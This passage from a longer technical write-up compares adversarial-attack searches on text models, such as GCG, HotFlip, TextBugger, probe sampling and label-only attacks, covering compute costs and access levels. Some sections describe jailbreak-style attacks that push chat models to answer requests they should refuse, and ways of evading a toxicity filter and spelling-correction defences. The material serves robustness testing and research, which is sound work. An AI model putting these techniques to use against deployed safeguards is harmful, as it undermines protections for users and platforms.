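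The extra tokens start as mask tokens. In each round, the search computes the gradient at one of them on a batch of reviews and shortlists the k tokens with the highest gradient estimates. It then tries each of the k tokens in that position, running the model on a second batch, and keeps the best. The second batch guards against tokens that suit only the reviews used to compute the gradient. At the end of each round, the search measures the prompt on a third set of reviews, and it returns the prompt that did best there across all rounds.

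Scores from a batch are exact only for the reviews in it. With small batches, a token can score best by chance because of which reviews were included, just as a candidate can score best by chance because of random dropout.

Shin and colleagues tried shortlists of 10 and 100 tokens for film reviews. With their best prompt and no change to its weights, RoBERTa classified 91.4% of the test reviews correctly, compared with 85.2% with a prompt they had written by hand. For BERT, the figures were 82.3% and 63.2%. The best RoBERTa prompt added the words "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally", which a person would be unlikely to try. On a test of factual knowledge, BERT's first answer was correct 43.3% of the time with prompts found by the search, compared with 34.1% with the best earlier single prompts. Here, Shin and colleagues barred proper nouns and known answers from the extra tokens, so that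 the search could not put common answers in the prompt.

These were good results for 2020, but Shin and colleagues say the search is sometimes brittle because it is greedy. When most training examples had the same label, the prompts often just made that label more likely for every input.

### Greedy coordinate gradient

AutoPrompt changes one place at a time and tests every token on that place's shortlist. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023, considers all the places together and tests a random sample. It is best known for attacks on chatbots, but it works with any loss that has a gradient. *Talking Nonsense* (2024) sets out the procedure for lowering a loss:

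1. Run one forward and one backward pass on the current text.
2. At each place, keep the K tokens with the best gradient estimates.
3. Make B copies of the text. In each copy, pick a place at random and replace its token with a random one from that place's shortlist.
4. Run the model on all B copies and keep the one with the lowest loss.
5. Repeat from the new text for a set number of rounds.

Each position has its own shortlist, so the search never uses the estimates to compare swaps at different positions. It also ignores the order of the tokens within a shortlist. Li and colleagues measured that order and found it close to random, in which case ignoring it loses little.

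*Talking Nonsense* used texts of 20 tokens and set both K and B to 256. The shortlists then hold 20 × 256 = 5,120 swaps, and each round tests about 5% of them. A given round will probably miss the best swap even if it is on a shortlist, though a later round may find a similar one. This version of the search also moves to the best of the B copies even when the current text has a lower loss. That can help it escape a local minimum but can also undo progress, so saving the best text found so far is worthwhile.

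*GPT, But Backwards* (Skapars, Manino and colleagues, 2025) applied GCG to recovering the text that was given to a model. The only information available about that text is the model's next-token probabilities, and the search looks for an input that produces the same ones. The loss is the distance between the candidate's probabilities and the original ones, so it is zero when they match exactly. The test used 10,000 random inputs of one to ten tokens and TinyStories-33M, a small model with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens.

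Skapars and colleagues tried values of K from 4 to 256 and chose 128. Their version of GCG tested 700 candidates per round for 700 rounds and accepted a swap only if it lowered the loss. It recovered 11.8% of the inputs completely and put the right token in 29.1% of positions. ARCA, an older method that works through the positions one at a time, recovered 10.1% of the inputs completely and got 15.9% of positions right with about the same number of forward passes. This suggests that searching all positions together works better, although ARCA also computes its gradients differently, by averaging them over random tokens.

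Skapars and colleagues' own method, SODA, did far better than either, recovering 79.5% of the inputs in a similar time. It gives every token in the vocabulary a weight at each position and adjusts the weights by gradient descent. After every adjustment, it runs the model on the tokens with the largest weights to see whether they reproduce the output. SODA therefore also uses a forward pass to check real text, but it computes its gradients on weighted blends of tokens.

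This result is the opposite of Charmer's, where adjusting weights by gradient worked worse than scoring candidates exactly. Charmer's exact search could test every character at its chosen positions, while GCG could test only a tiny share of the half a million swaps available for a ten-token input. The loss may also matter. When Skapars and colleagues gave the searches only the model's output text, without its probabilities, SODA recovered 3.6% of the inputs and GCG 1.7%.

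GCG's results also vary by chance from run to run. Cardoso and colleagues ran it several times from the same starting text to find inputs that strongly activated a chosen feature. The best and worst runs typically differed by 20% of the strongest activation they knew of from ordinary text. A single failed run is therefore weak evidence that no effective input exists.

### How long the shortlist should be

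The published sizes vary widely, and they don't have the same effect on the number of forward passes:

| Search | Goal | Shortlist per place | Candidates tested per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shin and colleagues | Classify film reviews | 10 or 100 | The whole shortlist |
| *Talking Nonsense* | Make a chosen output likely | 256 | 256 |
| Skapars and colleagues | Recover an input | 128 | 700 |
| Cardoso and colleagues | Activate a feature | 512 | 32 |

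In AutoPrompt, doubling the shortlist doubles the number of forward passes needed to choose a token. In GCG, the batch size B sets the number of passes, and a longer shortlist only spreads them over more candidates. Suppose the best 128 tokens at each of ten positions include 10 useful swaps in total, and the next 128 at each position add 2 more. A batch of 700 random draws will hit a useful swap about 5.5 times on average with the shorter lists and 3.3 times with the longer ones. A longer shortlist is better only if it adds enough good candidates to make up for the extra poor ones, or if the search has already used up the good ones on the shorter list.

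The tester can choose a starting shortlist size from a random sample of exactly scored candidates, like the one used to check the estimate. A shortlist of 256 from a vocabulary of 50,000 is the top 0.5% by estimate, which corresponds to the top five in a sample of 1,000. If those five include one of the sample's ten best candidates by exact score in half the texts, 256 is a reasonable start. Five candidates chosen at random would include one in only about one text in twenty. If the top five do no better than that, the tester can check the top 20, 50 and 100 to see where the good candidates begin to appear.

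The search can also adjust the size as it runs. *Accelerating Greedy Coordinate Gradient and General Prompt Optimization via Probe Sampling* (2024) does this with a shortlist chosen by a small draft model instead of a gradient. In each round, both models score a small probe set of candidates, and the search measures how well their rankings agree. The large model then scores the draft model's best

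(1 − α) × B / R

candidates, where α is the agreement and R is 8. With B = 512, an agreement of 0.9 gives a shortlist of about 6, and an agreement of 0.25 gives 48. The same idea should work for gradient estimates, but the probe set has to come from the whole edit set, since the order within even a good shortlist can be random.

A search that stops improving may need a longer shortlist, or it may not have tested all of its current one. In Skapars and colleagues' setting, ten positions with 128 tokens each give 1,280 possible swaps, and the 700 random draws in a round cover only about 42% of them. If the text stays the same, five rounds cover about 94%. If the search still hasn't improved by then, it makes sense to lengthen the shortlist.

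The gradient ranks of the winning swaps also help the tester choose the length of the shortlist. If most winners come from the top quarter of the shortlist, the tester can shorten it. If they are spread evenly down to the last rank, there are probably more good candidates just beyond the cut-off.

A larger shortlist will not help much with candidates that the gradient ranks near the very bottom, such as the punctuation and formatting tokens that Cardoso and colleagues found. Their search, ADAPT, avoids this problem by taking about half its swaps from the gradient shortlist and half from the model's next-token predictions. It produced a stronger activation than GCG for 70.4% of 486 features. Some of this improvement comes from ADAPT's other changes, which include a beam search to find good starting texts and separate groups of texts that do not compete with one another.

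A simpler safeguard is to reserve a tenth of each batch for tokens drawn at random from the whole vocabulary. If a random token is as likely to score best as a shortlisted one, the gradient is not helping and the tester can stop computing it. If the whole edit set fits into one or two batches, scoring everything is better, because a shortlist would save little time and could leave out the best edit.

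## Counting what each method costs

A gradient shortlist can leave out the best edit, so it is worth using only if it saves enough computation. A tester can compare the methods by converting each one's computation into an equivalent number of forward passes on a text of the same length.

### The cost of one gradient

According to EleutherAI, a forward pass takes about two arithmetic operations per model parameter per token, and a full backward pass takes about four. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains that the backward pass takes more because, during training, it computes two gradients in each layer, one for the layer's weights and one for its input.

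An attacker does not change the weights, so only the gradient for the input matters. In linear layers, which hold most of a transformer's parameters, Epoch AI counts about as much arithmetic for computing this gradient as for a forward pass. A gradient estimate needs both a forward and a backward pass, so it takes about as much arithmetic as two forward passes. Most software also computes the weight gradients unless the attacker marks the weights as fixed, which raises the total to about three. Long texts raise it a little further, because comparing tokens with each other in the attention layers takes twice as much arithmetic in the backward pass as in the forward pass.

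The gradient also needs more memory per text. A plain forward pass can discard each layer's results once the next layer has used them, but a backward pass needs results from every layer. A formula in *On-Device Fine-Tuning via Backprop-Free Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2025) gives about 170 MB for the results kept when training a model the size of the smaller BERT on one 200-token text. The weights take about another 440 MB. An attack can keep less, because a linear layer's input is needed only for its weight gradient, which an attack doesn't use. Scoring 500 candidates in one batch may well take more memory than one gradient, because the processor works on all 500 texts at once.

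A tester who runs short of memory can use activation checkpointing, which *Know What You Need* (2026) describes. It stores the results of only some layers and recomputes the rest with a second forward pass, so a gradient estimate takes about three passes instead of two. *ZOIF* (2026) reports memory use for a different task, estimating how much each training example influences a Llama model with a billion parameters. Peak memory was 3.91 GB with gradients and 2.96 GB with forward passes alone. Checkpointing, combined with moving stored results off the graphics processor, reduced the gradient method's peak to 3.18 GB but nearly tripled its running time.

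The last step to count is the dot products that turn the gradient into estimates. With L editable places, |V| tokens in the vocabulary and d numbers in each embedding, they take about 2L|V|d operations. HotFlip's classifier has small embeddings, so a 200-character text with a 70-character alphabet needs only 700,000. By the sizes that Skapars and colleagues list, estimates for the whole vocabulary of Qwen-2.5-3B take about 620 million operations per place, a tenth of the computation needed to run the model on one token. For the much smaller GPT-2 Small, the share is 45%, so estimates for all 50,257 tokens at every place in the text still take less computation than one extra forward pass.

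### HotFlip's count

HotFlip's beam search keeps b texts at each of r steps, so it needs about br forward passes and br backward passes. To use exact scores instead, the search would have to run the model on every possible replacement at every position in each text. This would take about brL|V| forward passes for texts of L characters and an alphabet V. The table gives the counts for a text of 200 characters, an alphabet of 70 and ten edits. In the one-shot search, the attacker makes the ten best-scoring edits together, without recomputing the scores after each one.

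| Search | With gradient estimates | With exact scores |
|---|---|---|
| One-shot | 1 forward, 1 backward | 14,000 forward |
| Greedy | 10 forward, 10 backward | 140,000 forward |
| Beam of 10 | 100 forward, 100 backward | 1,400,000 forward |

These figures are slightly too high because a beam search starts from a single text and each character has only 69 possible replacements. The true counts in the last row are 91 gradients and 1,255,800 forward passes.

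If a gradient costs two forward passes, the beam search with estimates costs the equivalent of 200, or one seven-thousandth of the exact version. At a thousand passes a second, that is a fifth of a second instead of 23 minutes. Both are tiny compared with trying every combination of ten replacements. By a formula on the conference poster of Ebrahimi and colleagues, that would take about

L! / (r!(L − r)!) × |V|^r ≈ 6 × 10³⁴

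forward passes.

The poster also reports that the gradient method needed one more character flip on average to make the classifier err, but ran much faster. The extra flip is a noticeable error for a tester who wants the smallest number of edits that works, because many successful attacks change only a few characters.

Insertions and deletions need no extra passes. But Ebrahimi and colleagues found them n times slower to generate than flips, where n is the maximum word length the classifier allows. They left them out of adversarial training for this reason. The extra time goes into adding up the estimates for every letter that shifts. A running total would avoid most of it, since the estimate for shifting a given letter one place is the same wherever the insertion was.

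### How many candidates the rules permit

For word edits, how much time a gradient estimate saves over scoring every edit depends mostly on which replacements the rules allow. If any word in a 50,000-word vocabulary can replace any word in a 20-word sentence, there are about a million one-word edits, and scoring them all takes about 17 minutes at a thousand forward passes a second. If each word has 14 permitted synonyms, there are 280 edits, and scoring them takes about a quarter of a second.

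With M candidates and a shortlist of k, exact scoring takes M passes per edit and the combined method takes about k + 2. A shortlist of 50 would reduce the 280 passes to 52. This saves a fraction of a second, too little to justify the risk that the shortlist leaves out the best synonym. With a million candidates, exact scoring would take a million passes per edit, so there is little choice but to use a shortlist.

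Suppose the tester attacks 1,000 such sentences with a greedy search of five edits each. Exact scoring takes 1.4 million passes, or 23 minutes, with synonyms and five billion passes, or 58 days, with the whole vocabulary. Whether exact scoring is practical therefore depends on the number of permitted candidates, and a tester should count them before computing any gradients. It is also possible to reduce the number of candidates without gradients, as Charmer does, using 1,334 passes per edit on short film reviews.

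### What a two-stage search spends

When a search uses gradients to shortlist candidates and forward passes to choose among them, the forward passes account for nearly all the computation. The version of GCG in *Accelerating Greedy Coordinate Gradient and General Prompt Optimization via Probe Sampling* runs for 500 rounds and tests 512 candidates in each. Scoring them takes 256,000 forward passes, while the 500 gradients take about as much computation as 1,000 forward passes, or 0.4% of the total. Halving the number of candidates would therefore almost halve the computation.

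Skapars and colleagues give a similar count for recovering a model's input. GCG tests 700 candidates and computes one gradient in each of its 700 rounds, which takes 490,700 forward passes in total. ARCA takes about as many, and the ten gradients it averages for each choice of token make up only about 3% of the work.

Half a million passes is small compared with a full search. The model Skapars and colleagues used has 50,257 possible one-token inputs and 2.5 billion possible two-token inputs. They call brute force impractical for anything longer than one token.

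SODA, the paper's own method, takes one gradient and one forward pass per step. It runs for up to 100,000 steps, so the whole search uses the equivalent of at most 300,000 forward passes. SODA recovered far more inputs than GCG in a similar time, so computing more gradients was a better use of the time on this problem than computing additional exact scores.

### Scoring a whole vocabulary

Scoring every token exactly is practical when only one token can change. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) did this with ten open reward models in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*. A reward model gives a reply a numerical score for how much people would like it, and developers use these scores to train chatbots. Four of the ten models were based on Gemma 2 and had 2 to 27 billion parameters, and the other six were based on the Llama 3 family and had 3 or 8 billion.

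Christian and colleagues prompted ten models to name the greatest thing ever in one word, and scored every token in each model's vocabulary as a reply. The vocabularies have about 256,000 tokens for the Gemma models and 128,000 for the Llama models, so this took about 1.8 million scores. They did the same for the best thing ever and the worst, for a total of about 5.4 million scores.

This gave them a complete ranking, so they could see, for example, that some tokens scored well as both the best and the worst thing, and that models with similar training ranked the same tokens very differently. A gradient shortlist would not have been enough, because it leaves nearly all the vocabulary without an exact score.

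Scoring every two-token reply was already impractical. A Gemma model has about 65 billion of them, which would take two years at a thousand forward passes a second. For replies of two or more tokens, Christian and colleagues used GCG with a loss that measured the distance from a desired reward. They added the changes from *Faster-GCG*, which were especially important for replies of two to five tokens, where the original algorithm tends to get stuck in loops.

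On the smallest Gemma model, the best single token scored about 4.6, and the guided search found very short replies that scored more than 9. The complete ranking of single tokens was therefore of little use for estimating how high the reward could go. Exhaustive search does guarantee finding the best single token, though, and there is no such guarantee that the replies found by guided search are the best ones.

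Exhaustive scoring can also finish a search that began with gradients. In the tests by Skapars and colleagues, an earlier method, PIA, first adjusted the embeddings by gradient. It then went through the input once from left to right, trying nearly every token in the vocabulary at each position. For ten tokens, this second stage takes about 500,000 forward passes, as many as the whole GCG search. PIA recovered 19.7% of the inputs completely, compared with 11.8% for GCG, although much of PIA's success may come from its first stage.

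### Batches and shared beginnings

The number of passes is only a rough guide to running time. A graphics processor running one short text leaves most of its capacity idle, so a batch of 100 candidates may take little longer than one. Once the batch fills the processor, time grows in proportion to the number of candidates. Batching helps exact scoring more than gradient estimates, because the backward pass has to wait for the forward pass and often runs on a single text.

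Many candidates also begin with the same tokens. A left-to-right language model can store its results for this shared beginning and reuse them. According to *Prefix Sharing Is a Sorting Problem* (2026), common serving software shares computation between two inputs only up to the first token where they differ.

The saving therefore depends on where the edits are. Suppose a text has 200 tokens and the attacker can change only the last 20. Changing the first of these requires recomputing 20 tokens and changing the last requires recomputing one, so the average is 10.5 instead of 200. If the attacker can change any token, the average is about 100. If a trigger is at the front of the text, almost nothing can be reused. With BERT, nothing can be reused wherever the edit is, because the model uses context from both directions and a change to one token affects the results for all the others.

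Real software saves somewhat less computation. *Fairway* (2026) reports that vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, stores results in blocks of 16 tokens and stops reusing them at the first block that differs. In the example with 20 editable tokens at the end, this raises the average number of recomputed tokens from 10.5 to 17.6, which is still an elevenfold saving.

Reuse can also slightly change the model's output. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), the gain in requests served per second ranged from zero to more than fivefold, but reuse also changed the generated text for 30% to 52% of prompts. The likely cause is rounding differences from doing the same arithmetic in a different order. The effect on a single loss should be small, but it could swap the ranking of two nearly tied candidates. A tester can score the original text and all the candidates the same way,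 then rerun the winner without reuse.

### A smaller model as a filter

Probe sampling reduces the number of passes through the target model by first ranking the candidates with a smaller model. With 512 candidates, Llama 2 as the target and GPT-2 as the small model, the average agreement between their rankings was 0.45. By the formula given earlier, this leaves a shortlist of about 35. The target model also scores a probe set of 32, so it makes about 67 passes per round instead of 512.

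GPT-2 has to score all 512 candidates, but it is so small that this takes only about as much computation as nine passes of Llama 2. In tests in *Accelerating Greedy Coordinate Gradient and General Prompt Optimization via Probe Sampling*, probe sampling cut the arithmetic to a fifth and the time per round from 9.2 to 2.6 seconds. It also cut AutoPrompt's time on film reviews from 228 to 127 seconds, using a smaller RoBERTa model to rank candidates for a larger one. The accuracy of the resulting prompts fell from 91.4% to 90.6%.

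It is less clear that GPT-2's ranking helped. The paper scores the agreement between rankings using Spearman's formula with a 3 in place of the 6, so the score is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for reversed ones and 0.5 for unrelated ones. If the software follows this formula, an average of 0.45 means that GPT-2 ranked the candidates no better than chance. The saving may then have come only from testing fewer candidates. Running GCG with 67 random draws from the gradient shortlist would have tested this without a second model.

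### Predicting the gradient

Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*, remove the backward pass from the attack instead. They first compute real gradients on training prompts and fit a linear regression that predicts the gradient's direction from the model's internal values at a middle layer. During the attack, the model runs only as far as that layer, and the regression predicts the gradient's direction.

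The first test of predicted gradients used one-step attacks meant to make chat models answer requests they should refuse. These attacks shift the embeddings slightly and so do not produce real text. On Qwen3-4B, predicted gradients raised the number of successful attacks per second from 0.65 to 4.11, but the success rate fell from 12.6% to 6.8%.

Stopping early probably explains much of the speedup. If the prediction needs only the first quarter of the layers, it takes a quarter of the compute of a forward pass, while a real gradient takes the compute of two or three. So the gradient takes 8 to 12 times as much compute as the prediction, and the measured number of attempts per second rose about twelvefold.

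Successes per second is a useful measure for someone who needs many adversarial examples, for example to train a model, and has plenty of texts to try. A tester with a fixed set of texts wants to know how many are vulnerable, and predicted gradients would find about half as many as real ones. Ten steps with real gradients succeeded on 35.6% of the same prompts but produced only 0.18 successes per second.

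The regression also has to be trained for each model and type of prompt. In one experiment, training took between 160 and 260 seconds, and the faster attacks saved that much time after 1,280 to 2,113 texts. Results were worse on a second set of 50 prompts, where predicted gradients succeeded on none for Qwen3-4B or Llama 2, while the one-step attack with real gradients succeeded on 6% for each model.

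For attacks that change tokens, Ciosek and colleagues used predicted gradients to choose GCG's shortlists and kept the exact scoring. The success rates hardly changed. On the first set of prompts, they went from 49.4% to 50.9% for Qwen2.5-3B, from 17.2% to 19.4% for Llama 2 and from 5.0% to 4.4% for Qwen3-4B. The attacks ran 1.5 to 3 times as fast and produced 2 to 2.4 times as many successes per second in the settings where they had any successes.

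This speed-up is much larger than one would expect from the pass counts. If each round tested 512 candidates, removing the gradient would save less than 1% of the arithmetic, but a speed-up of 1.5 to 3 times means the gradient took between a third and two thirds of the running time. Either the rounds tested far fewer candidates, or the gradient step ran much less efficiently than the batched scoring. A tester should time both stages on the actual hardware before deciding which to speed up.

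Success rates stay steady because the attack still uses exact scoring to choose from each shortlist, so the prediction only has to put some useful tokens among the 64. Random shortlists might also contain useful tokens, without a gradient or a regression. Ciosek and colleagues tested random text, but without any search, so their results do not show whether predicted gradients give better candidates than random selection.

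## What access to the model each method needs

Counting passes assumes that the tester can run both forward and backward passes. Exact scoring needs only the model's outputs, but a gradient estimate needs the parameters of the model or of a similar one used in its place.

"Black-box" describes the attacker's access to the model, and "exact" describes how the attack scores candidates. The two are easy to confuse. A tester who has the parameters can still use exact scores, as Charmer's designers did on models they ran themselves, and an attacker without the parameters can use gradient estimates computed on another model. It is clearest to classify an attack by the least access it needs, which for Charmer is access to the model's scores.

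Black-box access has several levels. *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* (Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi, 2020) distinguishes attacks that use the model's probabilities from attacks that use only its top label. Many hosted language models provide a level in between, returning probabilities for only a few likely tokens.

| What the tester gets | Methods that work | What is missing |
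|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Gradient estimates, exact scores, and shortlists that combine them | Nothing, unless part of the system blocks the gradient |
| Scores for all classes | Exact scores, including deletion ranking and Charmer | The gradient, so every candidate takes a query |
| Scores for a few outputs | Exact scores, while the outputs in the loss stay on the list | The loss, once one of those outputs drops off the list |
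| Labels only | Searches that start from a text the model gets wrong | The size of any effect that leaves the label unchanged |

Probabilities for all classes are enough to compute either of the usual losses. The Carlini-Wagner loss uses the difference between two labels' scores before the softmax turns them into probabilities, and this difference equals the difference between the labels' log probabilities.

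A short list of token probabilities causes trouble mainly when the tester wants one particular wrong answer. Suppose the last token on the list has a probability of 0.1%. If the wanted answer is not listed, its probability is at most 0.1%, so its loss is at least 6.9, but the tester cannot tell which edits lower that loss until one happens to put the answer on the list. Raising the loss on the true label is easier, because that label usually starts near the top and the model has already made an error by the time the label drops off.

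### What hosted language models return

OpenAI's developer reference page *Create a model response* lists log probabilities as an optional output. For each token of the answer, a developer can get its log probability and those of up to 20 of the most likely tokens at that position. The optional outputs do not include gradients.

According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, as of November 2026, developers can request log probabilities from some reasoning models only if they set the reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not have that setting, so a tester gets only their text. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do have it, but with reasoning switched off, a model may make different errors from the version people use.

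Google's *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* demonstrates log probabilities with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, on Vertex AI. Documentation for LangChain, a library for working with language models, gives a range of 1 to 20 candidate tokens per step. However, in *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*, a developer reported on Google's forum that a newer interface lacked these settings. Testers therefore need to check the interface and settings as well as the model. Some hosted classifiers are more open. Jev, for example, gives a probability for every permitted answer.

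If a model returns only text but samples its answers at random, a tester can estimate the probability of a given answer by repeating the query. If the true probability is 50%, 100 repeats give a standard error of 5 percentage points. Telling 50% from 52% takes about 5,000 queries for each text, if the gap must be two standard errors of the difference. That is too many for comparing thousands of candidates, but a few dozen repeats are enough to check whether a finished attack works reliably.

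### TextBugger with and without parameters

Li, Ji and colleagues (2018), in *TEXTBUGGER*, tested an attack at two levels of access. Both versions use the same five kinds of edit: inserting a space into a word, deleting a letter, swapping two adjacent letters, replacing a character with one that looks similar or is adjacent on the keyboard, and replacing the whole word with one of its five nearest neighbours in a word-vector space.

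When TextBugger has the model's parameters, it computes the Jacobian, which contains the derivative of each class's score with respect to each word, and ranks the words by the derivative for the true class. Without the parameters, it first runs the model on each sentence separately and discards sentences whose label differs from the whole document's. It starts with the remaining sentence that scores highest for that label and applies deletion ranking to its words.

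From there, each version tries all five edits on the highest-ranked word, runs the model on each result, and keeps the edit that most lowers the true label's score. So even the white-box version uses the gradient only to choose which word to edit, and chooses the edit by exact score.

| Access | IMDB film reviews | Short film reviews | Toxic comments | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters (three models) | 86.7–95.2% | 80.2–92.7% | 82.5–94.8% | Hundreds of texts per second |
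| Scores (ten models for reviews, five for comments) | 65.7–100% | 65.5–98.8% | 58.2–82.1% | 0.01–134 seconds per text |

These success rates do not show how much the gradient helped, because the two versions attacked different models. Li and colleagues trained the three white-box models themselves, while most of the black-box targets were commercial services. Yoo and colleagues' tests on BERT compare the two rankings better. In those tests, the gradient ranking did slightly better on short reviews and clearly worse on long ones.

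The attack times are also hard to compare. Attacking an IMDB review without access to the model's parameters took an average of 0.03 seconds on fastText (a small downloadable model), 4.61 seconds on Amazon's service and 134 seconds on TheySay's. Most of this variation probably comes from how quickly each service answers.

### Searching with labels alone

When a model returns only a label, most single edits appear to have no effect, even one that lowers the probability of the true label from 99% to 51%. Most label-only attacks therefore start from a heavily altered text that the model already gets wrong, then work back towards the original.

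Saxena (2020), in *TextDecepter*, presented an early label-only attack on text classifiers. Maheshwary and colleagues published theirs a few months later. It has three stages:

1. Replace words at random positions with random synonyms until the label changes, or until 30% of the words are different.
2. Put original words back, starting with those that bring the text closest to the original in meaning, and stop before the label changes back.
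3. Improve the result with a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of up to 30 altered texts. In each round, it combines pairs of texts and tries original words or closer synonyms at the altered places. It discards any text that the model labels correctly.

If f(x′) is the model's label for the altered text, the search problem is

max similarity(x, x′) over all permitted x′ with f(x′) ≠ y.

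The attacker ranks texts by similarity instead of loss. A separate sentence encoder computes the similarity, so ranking requires no queries to the target. The attacker uses the target's label only to check whether a text is acceptable. For IMDB reviews, the random start changed 20.1% of the words, and the full search reduced this to 3.1%.

Against BERT on short film reviews, the label-only attack lowered accuracy from 86.0% to 7.4% and changed 10.7% of the words. TextFooler, which uses the model's probabilities, lowered it to 11.5% and changed 16.7%. The label-only attack had less information but probably used many more queries. One round of its genetic algorithm can take about 1,500 queries (50 synonyms in each of about 30 texts), while TextFooler averaged 166 for a whole attack on such reviews.

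In *LBA*, Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026) compared TextFooler with their own label-only method, LBA, and four earlier label-only methods, giving both kinds of attack the same number of queries. The table shows the results against BERT, including the average share of words changed in successful attacks.

| Data | Queries allowed | TextFooler: success | TextFooler: words changed | Label-only: success | LBA: words changed | Earlier label-only attacks: words changed |
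|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | 50 | 13.7% | 11.4% | 90.7% | 14.0% | 21.6–31.0% |
| Short film reviews | 150 | 73.2% | 14.9% | 94.6% | 12.1% | 14.4–24.1% |
| IMDB reviews | 400 | 40.3% | 3.1% | 87.3% | 4.2% | 14.1–22.9% |
| IMDB reviews | 1,000 | 75.0% | 5.4% | 93.3% | 3.7% | 8.8–18.8% |

All five label-only attacks have the same success rate because they share the same random start, which already produces a wrong label. The search that follows only improves the text. TextFooler starts from the original text and uses many of its queries to rank words before it changes any, so a limit of 50 queries often stops it early. Its low figures for words changed at small query limits cover only the reviews it attacked successfully, which are probably the easiest.

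LBA also learns which words matter. It repeatedly proposes a synonym at one of the altered places and decides at random whether to query the model with the new text. A query is more likely if the text is fluent and close to the original, and if changes at that place have often produced a wrong label before. LBA's counts of these past successes serve the same purpose as deletion ranking, but it needs many yes-or-no answers to build them up. In a related approach, *PivotAttack* (2026) looks for a set of words that keep the label stable even when the other words change, then replaces words in that set with synonyms.

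Many of the successes on short reviews may not be real classifier errors, because the attack may have changed the review's meaning. Guo and colleagues used GPT-4o to label the texts that LBA produced with 50 queries. Its labels matched the true label for 66.2% of them, compared with 91.5% of the original reviews. Ten volunteers labelled texts from the 100-query attack and matched the true label 70.4% of the time. For the longer IMDB reviews, the volunteers matched it 90.6% of the time, so the attack preserved meaning much better there.

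### When full access is not enough

Having the parameters does not guarantee a useful gradient. Suppose a spelling corrector processes the Soweto sentence before the classifier receives it. The corrector turns "mooP" back into "mood", so the edit has no effect. The classifier's gradient may still predict a large effect, because it describes what would happen if "mooP" reached the classifier. The backward pass cannot continue through the corrector, because the corrector's output either stays the same or jumps to another word. A forward pass through the whole system gives the true score.

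In Li and colleagues' tests on IMDB reviews, a spelling correction service cut TextBugger's success rates against five of the black-box targets from between 70% and 100% to between 21% and 32%. That drop probably overstates the protection, because TextBugger does not appear to have run its candidate edits through the corrector when selecting them. An attacker who ran every candidate through both the corrector and the classifier could look for edits that survive correction, such as replacements with real words.

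One workaround is to assume during the backward pass that the corrector leaves its input unchanged. The resulting gradient is wrong for exactly those misspellings that the corrector repairs, but the tester can use it to shortlist candidates and then score them on the full system.

Subword tokenization causes a different problem for character edits. HotFlip's formula compares an old and a new embedding at the same position, but a character edit can change the number of tokens. For example, a tokenizer might keep "mood" as one token but split "mooP" into "moo" and "P". Every later token then shifts by one position, so no single token swap represents the edit. Summing estimates over shifted characters, as HotFlip does, would be unreliable here, so it is simpler to generate each misspelling, retokenize the text and run the model.

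The same difficulty can invalidate the result of a search over tokens. The search may choose "moo" followed by "d", but when the tester submits this as text, the tokenizer may encode "mood" as one token. The final score should therefore come from the text, not from the token sequence the search produced.

### Using another model's gradient

According to Wang and colleagues, attackers without the parameters can either query the target or train a substitute and hope that adversarial texts made with it also fool the target. The substitute can be an open model or one that the attacker trains on similar data. It gives the attacker gradients, but for a different model from the target. Li and colleagues tested the adversarial texts they had made with the parameters of their own models on five of the black-box targets, and the texts succeeded on only 14.5% to 31.4% of IMDB reviews. Direct attacks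 on those targets had succeeded at least 70% of the time.

Texts that stay very close to the original may transfer especially badly to other models. Maheshwary and colleagues' search stops just past the point where one model's prediction changes, and another model's prediction may change elsewhere. The IMDB reviews they altered to make BERT misclassify them lowered a convolutional network's accuracy from 89.2% to 85.0%. Universal triggers also transfer inconsistently.

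*Q-FAKER* (2025) assumes that the attacker cannot query the target model and does not have its training data, so the attacker trains a stand-in model on different data and gets one attempt per text. *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* (2025) trains its stand-in on coarse labels, which it creates with a clustering algorithm.

A tester who can get scores from the target doesn't have to rely on transfer. They can use the stand-in's gradient to make a shortlist of edits, then query the target to choose among them. If the two models split text into tokens differently, the tester has to convert each edit into ordinary text before scoring it.

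### Teaching a network to imitate HotFlip

Gil, Chai and colleagues (2019), in *White-to-Black*, used gradients to train an attacker that runs without them. They trained a toxicity classifier on comments from Wikipedia discussions, then ran HotFlip against it on 13,815 toxic comments. Each flip became a training example, with the text before the flip as the input and the flip's position and new character as the target. Their best network, DistFlip+, learned from 46,000 such examples. Given a new comment, it proposes a flip in 12 milliseconds without computing a gradient or running the classifier.

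DistFlip+ was 19 times as fast per attack as HotFlip with a beam of 5, and 39 times as fast as HotFlip with a beam of 10. It needed 5.05 flips on average to change the classifier's answer, while HotFlip needed 4.6 with the smaller beam and 4.5 with the larger. DistFlip+ was trained on examples from a slower version of HotFlip that shortlists flips by gradient and then scores them with forward passes. That version needed 3.2 flips but took 108 times as long as DistFlip+, so the network did not learn everything the exact scores contributed.

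Gil and colleagues then tried the attack on Perspective, Google's toxicity classifier, without access to its parameters. They used DistFlip+ to change each of 136 toxic comments until their own classifier gave a toxicity probability below 50%. Perspective's average probability fell from 0.90 to 0.67, and its label changed for 42% of the comments. The 42% includes changes from "toxic" to "uncertain", the label for probabilities between 0.3 and 0.7. In a separate check with a similar network, people judged 87.6% of the altered comments toxic, compared with 89.8% of unaltered ones.

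The 42% figure measures how well the attack transferred to one version of Perspective in 2019. Distillation made the attack fast, but the network learned its flips from a different classifier. Querying Perspective after each flip would have shown which comments needed more flips.

### Estimating the gradient from queries

Finite differences offer a way to approximate a gradient with forward passes alone. The tester moves one input number by a small amount h, measures the loss again and calculates

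[J(x + h) − J(x)] / h.

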